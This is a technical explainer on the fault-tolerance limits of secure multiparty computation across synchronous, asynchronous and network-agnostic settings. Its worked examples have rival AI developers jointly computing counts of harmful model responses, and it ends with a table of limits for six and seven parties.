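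When fewer than n/3 parties are corrupt, the parties can build a broadcast channel out of private channels, so they need no special equipment. If the broadcast has to finish within a fixed number of rounds, that number grows with t, the number of corrupt parties the protocol tolerates. Randomised methods need a constant number of rounds on average, but the constant is high.

Zero error has a practical advantage that may justify the lower limit. Asharov and colleagues point out that their perfectly secure protocols stay secure when the parties run many other protocols at the same time. A proof of statistical security for a single run does not guarantee this.

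### Settling for abort

Noticing a false share takes fewer parties than correcting it. Three developers who saw the shares 70, 96 and 60 would know something was wrong and could stop. A group that accepted security with abort might therefore hope to tolerate more corrupt members.

*New Upper and Lower Bounds for Perfectly Secure MPC* (Damgård, Patil and colleagues, 2026, EUROCRYPT) proves that perfect security with abort still requires t < n/3 in a synchronous network and t < n/4 in an asynchronous one.

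The polynomial method reaches this limit when the parties multiply shared values. With three developers, the shares of a product should lie on a parabola, but any three points with different x values lie on some polynomial of degree 2 or less, so the parties could not detect a false share. In general, they need 3t + 1 shares to detect t false ones on a polynomial of degree 2t.

Damgård and colleagues find that two rounds are enough in a synchronous network if the protocol is allowed to abort. According to *The Round Complexity of Perfect MPC with Active Security and Optimal Resiliency*, guaranteed output delivery is possible in four rounds for every function, while three are too few for some. The two extra rounds are worthwhile because no developer can then block the result.

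### What happens to a party that misses a deadline

In a synchronous network, honest parties always meet each round's deadline, so their inputs are always included and any party whose message is missing must be corrupt.

A party may refuse to share its input. Chaum and colleagues note that the others will know who it is, and ask, "What else can you do with someone who does not want to participate?" The parties must decide in advance whether to replace a missing input with a default value or leave it out. Asharov uses a default of 0, which would be a poor choice here because 0 is the best possible count of harmful responses. If C withheld its count of 20, the other three counts would add up to 24. The average would be 6 with a default of 0 and 8 if the group left C out, compared with 11 if C took part. C would look better with the default and escape measurement if left out, so the developers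 would do well to publish the names of those who dropped out.

Once C has shared its count, falling silent no longer helps it, because the others hold shares of the count and can finish without C. If C fails to share a value during a multiplication, the others can reconstruct that value. If C does not announce its share of the total, the remaining shares, 70, 96 and 47, still lie on the right line, and any two of them are enough to recover the total. A missing share does less damage than a false one because everyone knows which share is missing. It also identifies one of the t corrupt parties, leaving at most t − 1 others that might lie.

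These guarantees hold only if the network meets its deadlines. If A is honest but loses its connection for too long, the others treat it as corrupt and may leave out its count. A then counts as the one corrupt member the group can tolerate. If C lies in the same run, the group is left with the shares 96, 60 and 47 from B, C and D. These do not fall on a line, but the group cannot tell which one is false.

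## Why does the limit fall to a quarter when messages may be delayed without bound?

In an asynchronous network, nobody can tell a silent party from a slow one. If everyone had to wait for all n parties, a single silent party could stop the computation forever. Each party must therefore be able to continue after hearing from n − t parties.

Some of those n − t messages may be false. The t parties that have not answered may all be honest but slow, in which case all t corrupt parties have answered. A party that acts on the first n − t messages can therefore count on only n − 2t of them being true.

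In the example with four developers, the true shares of the total lie on the line 44 + 26x (modulo 101, as before). Suppose C again announces 60 instead of 21, and the network delays D's share. The shares that arrive are 70, 96 and 60, the same shares from which a group of three could not tell whether the total was 44, 75 or 67.

A fifth party, E, that holds shares but enters no count of its own would settle the question. Its share of the total is 73, which lies on the same line as 70 and 96. No other line passes through three of the four shares that have arrived, so the total must be 44. In general, the parties need 3t + 1 shares to correct t false ones on a polynomial of degree t. If they can rely on only n − t shares arriving, then n − t must be at least 3t + 1, so n ≥ 4t + 1, or t < n/4.

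This argument gives the right limit, but it has a gap because a party does not have to decide as soon as it has n − t shares.

### Opening a value takes only 3t + 1 parties

Four developers can recover the total. The shares 70, 96 and 60 do not lie on one line, so anyone who receives them knows that A, B or C has lied. Since at most one developer is corrupt, D must be honest. Its share will eventually arrive, so it is safe to wait. When D's 47 arrives, three of the four shares lie on the line 44 + 26x.

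If the first three shares lie on one line, nobody needs to wait. At most one of them is false, so at least two are true, and two points determine the line.

*Studies in Secure Multiparty Computation and Applications* (Canetti, 1995) turns this into a general procedure called on-line error correction. To recover a polynomial of degree d, a party waits until d + t + 1 of the shares it has received fit a single polynomial of degree d. At most t of these shares are false, so at least d + 1 are true and the polynomial is the right one. If the first d + t + 1 shares do not all fit one such polynomial, the party tries again each time another share arrives.

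The n − t honest parties will eventually supply enough shares if n − t ≥ d + t + 1, that is, if n ≥ d + 2t + 1. This is the same condition as in a synchronous network. Ordinary shares lie on a polynomial of degree t, so d = t and 3t + 1 parties are enough.

The procedure works only if every honest party holds a correct share, which nobody can guarantee in an asynchronous network with fewer than 4t + 1 parties.

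### Where the fifth party becomes necessary

Multiplication is one obstacle, because the product of two shared values lies on a polynomial of degree 2t. With d = 2t, the condition above becomes n ≥ 4t + 1.

When the developers multiplied 12 by 7, the four products of their shares were 53, 82, 70 and 17. If D stays silent, the others have to continue with three values. Any three points lie on a polynomial of degree 2 or less, so if C entered 71 instead of 70, the group would get 85 instead of 84 without noticing.

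With a fifth party, the group can look for four products that lie on one parabola. At most one of the four is false, so at least three are true, and three points determine a parabola. For larger groups, the parties look for 3t + 1 products that fit a polynomial of degree 2t. Only n − t parties are certain to supply a product, so n − t must be at least 3t + 1.

The products have to stay secret during this search, so the parties in Canetti's protocol reveal only check sums like those in the synchronous protocol. If the first set of products fails the check, the parties agree on a larger set and repeat the check.

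The synchronous protocol for t < n/3 multiplies in a different way, which might avoid this obstacle. Each party proves that it multiplied correctly, and 2t + 1 proven products are enough. But those proofs depend on verifiable secret sharing, which has its own problem when messages can be late.

In the synchronous version, a party that receives nothing accuses the dealer. In an asynchronous network, that party does not know whether its data are still coming, and the others cannot wait for an accusation that may never come, so they accept the sharing once n − t parties have confirmed to one another that their rows and columns match.

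Suppose A is a corrupt dealer that shares its count of 12 using the two-variable polynomial from earlier, but sends nothing to D. A, B and C confirm that their data match, so they accept. D must work out its row from the values where the row crosses the other developers' columns. B sends 50 and C sends 63, both correct, but A sends 40 instead of 37. Each pair of values gives a different line, so D's share could be 24, 30 or 79.

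Waiting does not help D, because no other party holds a value that could determine D's share. If there were a fifth party, E, it could send 89. The values from B, C and E would then all lie on the line 24 + 13x, so D's share would have to be 24. In general, D needs 2t + 1 honest parties among the n − t that confirmed the sharing. Since t of those n − t parties may be corrupt, n − 2t must be at least 2t + 1, which again gives n ≥ 4t + 1.

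Finding n − t parties that all match one another can be slow in a large group, because nobody knows a generally efficient method for this kind of problem. Canetti instead searches for a slightly looser pattern of matches that is easy to find and still determines a single secret.

### Why no protocol can do it with four

These obstacles concern particular methods, but Ben-Or, Kelmer and Rabin (1994) reported in *Asynchronous secure computations with optimal resilience* that error-free computation by any method is possible only if t < n/4, and sketched a proof for verifiable secret sharing. Abraham, Dolev and Stern (2020) turned the sketch into a full proof in *Revisiting Asynchronous Fault Tolerant Computation with Optimal Resilience*, showing that if n ≤ 4t, every asynchronous protocol for verifiable secret sharing has a non-zero probability of never ending.

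Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that any asynchronous protocol for reaching agreement has some endless runs if even one party may crash. But the total probability of these runs can be zero, as it is for a fair coin landing tails forever, so a protocol can still end with probability 1. With n ≤ 4t, verifiable secret sharing cannot guarantee even this, because its endless runs can have non-zero probability.

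The proof uses four parties, one of which may be corrupt. One of the four, the dealer D, shares a bit, 0 or 1. Suppose, for contradiction, that the protocol ends with probability 1 and always reveals the right bit when D is honest.

First suppose C is silent and the others are honest. A, B and D must finish the sharing without C, because C may be corrupt. The bit must stay secret, so A cannot learn it from its messages with B and D. Any conversation between A and B must therefore be equally likely whether the bit is 0 or 1.

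Now suppose that D is corrupt and C is honest but slow. D attacks as follows:

1. D guesses the random choices that A and B will make. It invents one run in which the bit is 0 and another in which the bit is 1, with the same conversation between A and B in both.
2. D sends A the messages from the run with 0 and sends B the messages from the run with 1. If D guessed correctly, which is unlikely but possible, A and B each see an ordinary run with an honest dealer, so both accept the sharing.
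3. D falls silent for good, and C's messages start to arrive. A, B and C must now reveal a bit without D.

After a successful attack, C reveals at least one of the values 0 and 1 with probability at most one half. Suppose that value is 0. If it is 1 instead, the rest of the argument works after swapping A with B and 0 with 1.

Next, suppose D is honest and shares a 0, while B is corrupt. The network delays all of C's messages during the sharing, and B follows the protocol until the sharing is finished. B then invents the messages it would have received from D if the bit had been 1, choosing them to fit its real conversation with A. Such messages exist because the conversation is equally likely with either bit. From then on, B acts as if the invented messages were real, and the network delays everything from D.

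A and C now see exactly what they would see after D's successful attack, so C reveals 0 with probability at most one half. But D is honest and shared a 0, so C should have revealed 0, which is a contradiction.

B invents its messages after the conversation with A is over, so its attack does not depend on a lucky guess and works almost every time, even though D's attack almost never does. Allowing some wrong answers therefore does not restore the guarantee that the protocol ends. Abraham and colleagues obtain the contradiction even for protocols that have to reveal the right bit only slightly more than half the time. The 1994 sketch covered only protocols that have perfect secrecy, make no errors and finish in a fixed number of rounds.

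A protocol can avoid the contradiction if A and C wait for D whenever A's and B's accounts conflict. If D is honest, its messages eventually arrive and show who is lying. If D is corrupt and its guess succeeded, A and C wait forever. Protocols that accept this small risk can tolerate any t below n/3, but they are not perfectly secure. Allowing the protocol to abort does not raise the limit for perfect security, which Damgård and colleagues showed in 2026 is n/4 even for security with abort.

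Canetti proves the limit for MPC directly. In his proof, a corrupt party sends random messages to two honest parties while the fourth party is delayed, and with a small probability the two honest parties output different answers. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021) constructs a function for which the corrupt party can make all the honest parties output the same wrong value, so agreeing on a common answer before they output anything would not protect them.

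### Agreeing on whose inputs count

*Asynchronous secure computation* (Ben-Or, Canetti and Goldreich, 1993) gave the first protocol that reaches the limit. It adapts the 1988 synchronous protocol and uses on-line error correction to recover the result. Canetti's thesis contains a full proof that the protocol is secure, completed 16 years before Asharov and Lindell published one for the synchronous protocol.

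The asynchronous protocol needs one extra step between sharing the inputs and starting the computation. With six developers and t = 1, each developer can wait for only five sharings to finish. Developer A may have seen every sharing finish except C's, while B may have seen every one except F's. Before they can add anything up, the developers have to agree on a single list, called the core set, of at least n − t parties whose inputs will be used.

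In the 1993 protocol, the parties agree on it in two stages:

1. Each party waits until it has seen n − t sharings finish. The parties then exchange their lists for about log₂ n rounds, adding names as more sharings finish. By the end, at least n − t names appear on every honest party's list.
2. The parties hold a separate yes-or-no vote on each of the n names, using a protocol for reaching agreement. A party votes yes if the name is on its list.

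If all honest parties vote yes on a name, the result is yes, so at least n − t names enter the core set. A name can enter only if at least one honest party voted yes on it. That party has seen the sharing finish, and verifiable secret sharing then guarantees that every other honest party will eventually receive its share. Decentralized Thoughts' *Agreement on a Core Set* (2023) calls a 1994 construction canonical, and Canetti notes that it is simpler.

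Each vote takes a constant number of rounds on average, but the parties have to wait for the slowest of n votes, which takes a number of rounds that grows with log n. *Perfectly Secure Asynchronous Agreement on a Core Set* presents a method that needs only a constant number of rounds on average. It is perfectly secure for any t below n/3, so agreeing on the core set does not lower the limit to n/4.

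### If corrupt parties can only fall silent

Ben-Or, Canetti and Goldreich also studied a weaker adversary that can read what the corrupt parties receive and make them stop sending messages, but cannot make them lie. Their protocol for this case tolerates any t below n/3, and they prove that no protocol can tolerate more.

If t parties are silent, the other n − t have to finish without them. But the silent parties may be honest and slow, and t of those still taking part may be pooling what they see. The remaining group must therefore protect its secrets against t of its own members. By the n/2 limit for passive corruption, this is possible for every function only if t is less than half of n − t, which gives t < n/3.

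For example, with three developers, A and B would need to be able to finish without C, but two parties cannot privately compute the "or" of their bits with information-theoretic security. Canetti shows that for some functions they could do no better than guess the answer at random.

### What the protocols cost

Early asynchronous protocols had to send a lot of data. In *Simple and Efficient Perfectly-Secure Asynchronous MPC*, Beerliová-Trubíniová and Hirt (2007) calculate that the data sent for each multiplication grew with n⁵ in the best earlier perfectly secure asynchronous protocol. Their protocol reduced this to n³, which matched the best perfectly secure protocol for synchronous networks at the time.

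Much of the saving comes from preparing random numbers in advance, as with Beaver triples. For each multiplication, the parties prepare a random number s that nobody knows and share it twice, once on a polynomial of degree t and once on one of degree 2t. To multiply 12 by 7, each party multiplies its own two shares and subtracts its degree-2t share of s. The parties then reveal the result, 84 − s. If s is 50, they all see 34, from which they learn nothing about 84. Each party adds 34 to its degree-t share of s to get an ordinary share of 84. Revealing a value on a polynomial of degree 2t requires 4t + 1 parties, so this simple method works only below the n/4 limit.

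The 1993 protocol requires agreement on a new set of parties during every multiplication. Beerliová-Trubíniová and Hirt's protocol requires only two such agreements for the whole computation, and they explain how to reduce this to one. Their protocol also requires some communication, mostly for broadcasts, that grows with n⁵ but does not depend on the number of multiplications.

*Perfect Asynchronous MPC with Linear Communication Overhead* (Abraham, Asharov and colleagues, 2024) presents a protocol in which the data sent per multiplication grows linearly with n. In all earlier perfectly secure asynchronous protocols, it grew at least as fast as n². Synchronous protocols had achieved linear growth nearly 15 years earlier.

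For six parties, n⁵ is 7,776, n³ is 216 and n² is 36. Traffic also depends on constant factors that these formulas leave out, so it may not fall by this much for a group of six. The improvement matters most for large groups and for computations with many multiplications, such as running a neural network.

### When the worst result is missing

Even with more efficient protocols, the computation may leave out the inputs of up to t honest developers, although they followed the protocol correctly.

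Suppose the six developers want to publish the highest of their counts, which are 12, 7, 20, 5, 9 and 13. With t = 1, the core set may contain only five of them. An adversary who controls the network can delay C's messages until the others have agreed on a core set without C. The published maximum then falls from 20 to 13, although every developer reported its count honestly.

Delays also change the average, which is 11 for all six counts. Without C, the average of the other five is 9.2. If the adversary delays D instead, whose count is only 5, the average rises to 12.2. Canetti's definition sets missing inputs to 0, so if C were missing, the average of all six would fall to about 7.7.

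A trusted outsider could not wait forever for C either. The definition of asynchronous security therefore allows the adversary to choose the core set, provided the choice does not depend on the honest parties' inputs. Under this condition the adversary cannot use the protocol to find out who has the worst count, though it can still guess, for example from a model's poor public record.

C could also leave itself out by staying silent. It could then blame a slow connection, and nobody could prove otherwise.

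The protocol publishes the core set with the result, so readers can at least see that a maximum of 13 covers only five developers. The group could refuse to accept a result until all six are included, but then any one developer could block it. If the group repeats the computation with a different core set, the difference between the two totals may reveal an individual developer's count.

Beerliová-Trubíniová and Hirt offer a partial remedy that requires messages to arrive on time only in the first round. Each developer first sends the others ordinary shares of its count, then enters the shares it has received into the asynchronous protocol along with its own count. If C loses its connection after the first round, the core set may still exclude it, but the other five have already entered their shares of its count of 20. The group can correct any false share among them and include C's count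 without revealing it.

An earlier protocol with weaker, computational security needed the first seven rounds to be on time, and the parties had to decide beforehand whether to rely on this. In the newer protocol, the parties do not need to know whether the first round was on time. If it was not, the computation still includes at least n − t inputs. Beerliová-Trubíniová and Hirt consider one punctual round realistic because the parties must agree before they start anyway on who is taking part and what to compute. However, an adversary who can delay C's first messages can still keep C's 20 out of the result.

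## Which changes of assumption alter the limits?

The n/3 and n/4 limits apply to groups that require zero error, a guaranteed result and protection against unlimited computing power. Developers can tolerate more corrupt members if they give up some of these requirements, or if they add special equipment or an outsider whom they partly trust. However, Damgård and colleagues proved that settling for security with abort does not let a group tolerate more corrupt members if it still requires zero error.

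### Accepting a tiny chance of error

When three developers held shares of a total and one announced a false share, the others could not tell which share was false. They could have discarded it if each share had come with proof of its origin.

In 1989, Rabin and Ben-Or, in *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority*, found a way to provide such proof without relying on a hard mathematical problem. Suppose A shares its count of 12 among A, B and C using the line 12 + 3x, so C's share is 21. A also picks two random numbers, y and b, where b is not 0, and computes

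c = 21 + by.

A gives y to C and gives b and c to B. When C later announces its share, it also sends y, and B accepts the share only if the equation holds.

If b = 5 and y = 8, then c = 61. To pass off 22 as its share, C would have to send 28 instead of 8, because 22 + 5 × 28 = 162, which is 61 modulo 101. But C does not know b, and each of the 100 possible values of b requires a different number, so C has a 1% chance of guessing correctly. With a prime p, the chance is 1/(p − 1), which is negligible for a 20-digit prime. B learns nothing about C's share in advance, since every possible share fits B's numbers for exactly one value of y.

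A corrupt dealer could misuse this check by giving B numbers that do not match C's, so that B would later reject C's true share. To prevent this, the dealer must supply 2k sets of numbers. C picks k of them at random and asks B to reveal its half of each. If any of these do not match, C asks the dealer to broadcast the share. If all of them match, C relies on the other k sets, and B will later accept the share if any of those match. The dealer can cheat only if exactly k sets match and C happens to pick those k. For k = 20, the chance that C picks them is about one in 138 billion.

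Once the parties can recognise false shares, they need only t + 1 true ones to recover a secret. The n − t honest parties can supply these if n is at least 2t + 1, so the limit rises to t < n/2. A group of six developers can then tolerate two corrupt members, and a group of seven can tolerate three.

The group must accept some chance of error. It also needs a broadcast channel, because parties with only private channels cannot build one when a third of them may be corrupt. Digital signatures can replace the channel, and the mathematical problem behind them has to stay hard only while the protocol runs. A rival that learns to forge signatures ten years later cannot change messages that have already arrived, and the shares it kept still reveal nothing about the inputs.

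Rabin and Ben-Or note that if C stops responding in a group of three, A and B could finish the computation by telling each other their inputs. This would not violate the definition of security, which protects secrets only from corrupt parties. To keep honest rivals from learning anything extra, Rabin and Ben-Or suggest protecting the secrets against t + 1 parties instead of t. This requires n ≥ 2t + 3, so six developers could tolerate only one corrupt member and seven only two.

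The 1989 protocol was cumbersome, partly because the parties could not add two authenticated shares without losing the authentication. In *Efficient Multiparty Computations Secure Against an Adaptive Adversary*, Cramer, Damgård and colleagues (1999) solved this by making each share the point at 0 on its own line. The holder receives the points at 0 and 1, and the recipient receives a point at a secret position. If the dealer uses the same secret position for several shares, the check also works for their sum.

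Cramer and colleagues' verifiable secret sharing sends less data by a factor of at least k²n, where 2⁻ᵏ is roughly the chance of error. For six developers and k = 40, that factor is 9,600, ignoring constants. They also found that one building block of the 1989 protocol, when used on its own, fails if the adversary can choose whom to corrupt during the run, but the complete sharing protocol is not affected.

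### The same concession when messages are late

In an asynchronous network, accepting a negligible error raises the limit from n/4 to n/3, again because the parties can recognise false shares. They need 2t + 1 true shares to multiply two secrets, and the n − t honest parties will eventually supply them if n is at least 3t + 1.

This is harder than in a synchronous network because a corrupt dealer may leave some honest parties without shares. *Asynchronous secure computations with optimal resilience* introduced Ultimate Secret Sharing, which guarantees that every honest party eventually receives a share and lets the parties check that the shares others announce are genuine. No protocol can exceed the n/3 limit in this setting, even if the corrupt parties only fall silent. The group also has to accept a small chance of a wrong result and a small chance that the protocol never ends.

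For a long time, this option required too much communication to be attractive. By 2024, the best protocol needed communication per multiplication that grew only linearly with n, but it also had a fixed overhead of order n¹⁴. Ji and Song (2026), in *Statistically Secure Asynchronous MPC with Linear Communication and O(n^5) Additive Overhead*, reduced this overhead to order n⁵ while keeping the communication per multiplication linear. For six developers, that cuts the overhead by a factor of about ten million, ignoring constants. The best comparable synchronous protocol has a fixed overhead of order n⁶, so the asynchronous protocol's overhead now grows more slowly with n.

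*New Techniques for Information-Theoretic Asynchronous MPC with Abort*, also by Ji and Song, reduces the fixed overhead further, to order n³, but corrupt parties can stop its protocol. *Concretely Efficient Asynchronous MPC from Lightweight Cryptography*, by Bandarupalli, Ji and colleagues (2024), had already achieved n³ with fairness, meaning that either everyone learns the result or nobody does, and n⁵ with guaranteed output delivery. Its protocols rely on a hash function, a public procedure that scrambles data, and its proofs treat the function's outputs as if they were random.

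Six developers in an asynchronous network can tolerate only one corrupt member, even if they accept a tiny chance of error, because the largest whole number below both 6/4 and 6/3 is 1. With a seventh party, accepting that chance raises the number of corrupt members they can tolerate from one to two.

### Protecting a single honest developer

A developer may not want to rely on any of its rivals being honest. SPDZ, a family of computationally secure protocols for synchronous networks, protects the developer's secrets even if all the other n − 1 parties are corrupt.

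SPDZ splits a secret into n random pieces that add up to it. For example, A could split 12 into 50, 30 and 33, whose sum, 113, equals 12 modulo 101. Anyone who lacks even one piece learns nothing about the secret.

Any three numbers add up to a possible secret, so the parties also need a way to detect false pieces. They hold pieces of a random key that nobody knows, say 7, and pieces of the key times the secret, 7 × 12 = 84. If C announces 34 instead of 33, the secret appears to be 13, and the product should then be 91 rather than 84. To hide the change, C would have to guess the key and add 7 to its piece of the product. In practice, the parties use a prime so large that a guess is almost certain to fail.

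The parties multiply using Beaver triples. When half or more of them may be corrupt, they cannot prepare these triples with information-theoretic security, as the earlier proof about the logical "or" of two bits shows. They therefore prepare the triples with techniques related to public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching secret key can read it.

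Li and Song (2026), in *Malicious Security Comes Free in SPDZ*, report that earlier protocols against active corruption sent at least 10n numbers per multiplication or needed a further kind of encryption. Their protocol sends 4n, the same as the best protocol against passive corruption. For six developers, this is 24 numbers instead of at least 60. These figures apply when the parties have a pseudorandom correlation generator, a tool that expands short random seeds into long lists of triples with hardly any communication.

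Tolerating n − 1 corrupt parties means accepting security with abort, which lets a corrupt party learn the result and withhold it from the others. C could wait until the other five developers have announced their pieces of the average, add its own piece to get 11, and send nothing.

Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that full security, including fairness and guaranteed output, is impossible in general without an honest majority, according to *On the Power of an Honest Majority in Three-Party Computation Without Broadcast* (Alon, Cohen and colleagues, 2020). Developers who want a guaranteed result therefore face the same n/2 limit with computational security as with statistical security.

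### Why hard problems help less when messages are late

In an asynchronous network, computational security does not raise the limit above n/3. Suppose three developers, A, B and C, want to tolerate one corrupt member, and the network delays everything that A and B send each other. A must be able to finish with C alone, because B might be corrupt and silent, and B must be able to do the same. If C is corrupt, it can give A a count of 5 and B a count of 20, so that A and B publish different averages. Signatures would prove that C had lied, but only after the results were published.

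According to *Asynchronous MPC with Abort* (Appan, Heath and Ren, 2026), settling for abort does not help here either, since it raises neither the number of corrupt parties the protocol can tolerate nor the number of honest inputs it is sure to include. The paper therefore studies a much weaker guarantee, under which the protocol must deliver the correct result only if every party is honest and at most A of them are slow. If the honest parties need not all stop together, this is possible for any number of corrupt parties t below n, provided that A < (n − t)/2. Six developers who fear three corrupt members can then be sure of a result if all six are honest and at most one is slow, but not if two are slow. If the honest parties must all stop or all finish, the limit is n/3 even when nobody is slow.

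Additional equipment can raise the limit to n/2 with guaranteed output:

- **Tamper-resistant counters.** Backes, Bendun and colleagues (2013), in *Asynchronous MPC with a Strict Honest Majority Using Non-equivocation*, give each party a trusted hardware module that numbers and signs its messages. The counter can only go up, so C cannot send different messages to A and B under the same number. The parties have to trust the hardware.
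- **One punctual broadcast.** Rambaud and Urban (2021), in *Almost-Asynchronous MPC under Honest Majority, Revisited*, describe protocols in which the parties begin with a synchronous broadcast and may then face unlimited delays. The original version from 2010 also needed a trusted organisation to distribute pieces of a decryption key, and Rambaud and Urban remove this requirement.
- **A blockchain.** This is a public record that keeps every entry but may take any length of time to add one. Choudhury, Hebbar and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)possibility of Asynchronous MPC with Honest Majority over Blockchains*, show that it raises the limit only if the parties also use public-key techniques and a trusted organisation prepares their keys. Otherwise the limit stays at n/3, even if corrupt parties only fall silent.

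A blockchain alone is not enough because it stops parties from sending contradictory messages but does not keep their inputs secret. If C stops responding, A and B must still compute the result without revealing their inputs to each other, and for some functions two parties cannot do this using only hash functions and secret-key encryption.

Developers can also keep the n/3 limit but hold cheats accountable when corruption exceeds it. *Accountable Asynchronous Multi-Party Computation* (Civit and Guerraoui, 2026) presents a computational protocol that does this. With six developers and t = 1, it gives every guarantee if one member is corrupt. If two or three are corrupt, they may prevent the computation from finishing, but they cannot falsify the result or learn the inputs. Four corrupt members might be able to do either, but every honest developer would then obtain publicly checkable evidence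 against all four. Such evidence could deter a company with a reputation to protect, though it would not undo a leak.

### Bringing in a helper

Another way to raise the asynchronous limit is to add an organisation that has no input of its own and that the developers only partly trust. *Breaking the Barrier for Asynchronous MPC with a Friend* (Karmakar, Kate and colleagues, 2025) uses such a helper to tolerate as many corrupt parties as synchronous protocols do. One of its protocols works for t < n/2, and another when a majority is corrupt. Both provide fairness, so nobody can learn the result and deny it to the rest, but neither guarantees a result.

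The model comes from earlier work on synchronous networks, including Karmakar, Koti and colleagues, in *Asterisk*. The developers trust the helper to do two things:

- It follows the protocol, although it may try to learn what it can from the messages it receives.
- It does not collude with any of the parties.

The parties keep their inputs hidden from the helper, so it has less power than the intermediary who sees every model and every test question.

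The ban on collusion is essential, however. In *Asterisk*, the helper generates the random numbers that mask every value, so a helper that gave these masks to a single developer would expose everyone's inputs. Karmakar and colleagues also prove that fairness against a corrupt majority becomes impossible if the corrupt parties send the helper what they have seen, even if the helper follows the protocol. An auditor that also works for one of the developers would therefore be a poor choice of helper.

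Trusting the helper makes the computation much more efficient. The helper prepares the triples and sends only three numbers per multiplication in total, and the parties need not communicate with one another during this stage. *Asterisk* tolerates n − 1 corrupt parties and contacts the helper only four times. In one experiment, 100 parties on a local network computed a million multiplications in about 20 seconds, not counting the preparation.

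The asynchronous protocols need more cryptography when a majority may be corrupt. Their preparation uses oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two messages and the receiver obtains one of them without revealing which. Karmakar, Kate and their co-authors prove that oblivious transfer is unavoidable in this setting. Their protocol for an honest majority needs only operations that take less computation.

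### When nobody knows whether the network is on time

So far, the developers have had to decide in advance which kind of network they have. Blum, Liu-Zhang and Loss note in *Always Have a Backup Plan* that synchronous protocols "become completely insecure when synchrony assumptions are violated". Asynchronous protocols avoid this risk but tolerate fewer corrupt parties, even when every message arrives on time.

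A network-agnostic protocol works in both cases without the parties knowing which one applies. It has two limits: tₛ, the number of corrupt parties it tolerates if the network is synchronous, and tₐ, the number it tolerates if the network is asynchronous. Patil and Patra, in *Perfectly-secure Network-agnostic MPC with Optimal Resiliency* (2024), prove that perfect security is possible if and only if

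n > 2 max(tₛ, tₐ) + max(2tₐ, tₛ).

For tₛ = 2 and tₐ = 1, the right-hand side is 4 + 2 = 6, so seven parties are enough. The best earlier protocol required n > 3tₛ + tₐ = 7, so it needed eight. Seven is also the minimum for tolerating two corrupt members in a network known to be synchronous, so not knowing whether the network is synchronous doesn't increase the number of developers needed.

This is not true of every group. Ten parties can tolerate three corrupt members if they know that the network is synchronous and two if they know that it is asynchronous. For tₛ = 3 and tₐ = 2, the formula gives 6 + 4 = 10, and the number of parties must exceed this, so a protocol that achieves both needs eleven. With ten parties, a protocol could tolerate either three corrupt members in a synchronous network and one in an asynchronous network, or two in each.

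Patil and Patra prove that no suitable protocol exists for ten parties. If one did, four organisations could run it among themselves, with P and Q each playing three of the ten parties and R and S each playing two. The protocol would then tolerate a corrupt P or Q in a synchronous network and a corrupt R or S in an asynchronous one. P and Q each hold a bit and want to know whether both bits are 1.

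1. If the network is synchronous and Q is corrupt, Q may refuse to exchange any messages with P. P must still get a result. The same holds for Q if P is the one that refuses.
2. If the network is asynchronous, it may delay all messages between P and Q although both are honest. They cannot distinguish this from the synchronous case, so both must finish without hearing from each other.
3. P and Q can then communicate only through R and S. Either of these may be corrupt, so what passes through R alone must reveal nothing about the bits, and the same goes for S.
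4. Let P's bit be 0 and Q's be 1, so the right answer is no. Q's messages with R do not tell it P's bit. There must therefore be some conversation with S that would lead Q to answer yes, or Q would answer no whatever P's bit was.
5. A corrupt S can guess that conversation and conduct it with Q while treating P honestly. If the guess is right, P answers no and Q answers yes.

The guess may rarely succeed, but perfect security does not allow any chance of failure.

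Patil and Patra reach the limit by using the gap between tₛ and tₐ. The dealer uses a two-variable polynomial of degree tₛ in each variable, so revealing the secret takes more than tₛ rows. The dealer can safely publish some rows to settle disputes without knowing whether the network is synchronous. If the network is asynchronous, the adversary holds only tₐ rows, so the dealer can publish up to tₛ − tₐ more. If it is synchronous, an honest dealer publishes only the rows of parties that missed a deadline or lied, and the adversary already has those rows.

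Publishing rows also helps to bind a dishonest dealer to a single secret. The parties begin with a group of n − tₛ parties whose rows match, and settling disputes enlarges it to n − tₐ, which is enough to determine a single secret even if some messages were late.

The protocol needs exponential time to find the first group, because the number of possible groups grows very quickly with n. With seven developers this hardly matters, because there are only 21 possible groups of five. The waiting times are a bigger problem. In a synchronous network with seven parties, each broadcast takes 81 times the maximum message delay. The first stage of sharing a secret can take more than 1,100 times that delay, or about 19 minutes if the parties allow one second for each message.

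Two protocols presented at the EUROCRYPT conference in 2026 improve on this. *Perfectly Secure Network-Agnostic MPC Comes for Free* (Ji, Liu-Zhang and Song, 2026) gives the first protocol to reach the exact limit with computation and communication that grow only polynomially. It runs existing synchronous and asynchronous methods for preparing Beaver triples and combines their output, which takes on the order of n² extra agreements. Its traffic per multiplication grows with n, on top of a fixed amount of order n⁶.

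*Fast and Efficient Perfectly Secure Network-Agnostic Secure Computation* (Asharov, Elsheimy and Stern, 2026) focuses on reducing waiting time. In earlier perfectly secure protocols of this type, the number of rounds grew with both the number of parties and the longest chain of multiplications. In this one, the expected number grows only with the chain. The traffic per multiplication is of order n², but the fixed overhead is only of order n⁴. If the constant factors were equal, seven developers would send less data with this protocol than with the other for computations of up to roughly 2,700 multiplications, and more for longer ones. Comparing a few counts would take far fewer multiplications than that, and running a language model would take far more.

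Groups that accept a negligible error or rely on computational security can use a looser condition, 2tₛ + tₐ < n. *Information-Theoretic Network-Agnostic MPC with Polynomial Communication* (Ji, Liu-Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the first efficient protocol for this case that does not rely on hard mathematical problems. It sends on the order of n² numbers per multiplication. A second version reduces this to the order of n by using signatures and secret-key encryption. Under the looser condition, six developers could tolerate two corrupt members if messages arrive on time and one if they do not, the same limits as if they knew which kind of network they had. Seven developers would have to choose between tolerating two corrupt members in either case and tolerating three if messages arrive on time but none if they do not.

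### The limits for six and seven parties

The table lists the largest number of corrupt parties that each set of assumptions allows. Where the parties do not know whether messages will arrive on time, the first number applies if messages do and the second if they do not. "Guaranteed" means guaranteed output delivery.

| Network | Security | Result | Condition | n = 6 | n = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
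| Synchronous | Perfect | Guaranteed or abort | t < n/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Asynchronous | Perfect | Guaranteed or abort | t < n/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Unknown | Perfect | Guaranteed | n > 2 max(tₛ, tₐ) + max(2tₐ, tₛ) | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Synchronous, with broadcast | Statistical or computational | Guaranteed | t < n/2 | 2 | 3 |
| Asynchronous | Statistical or computational | Guaranteed | t < n/3 | 1 | 2 |
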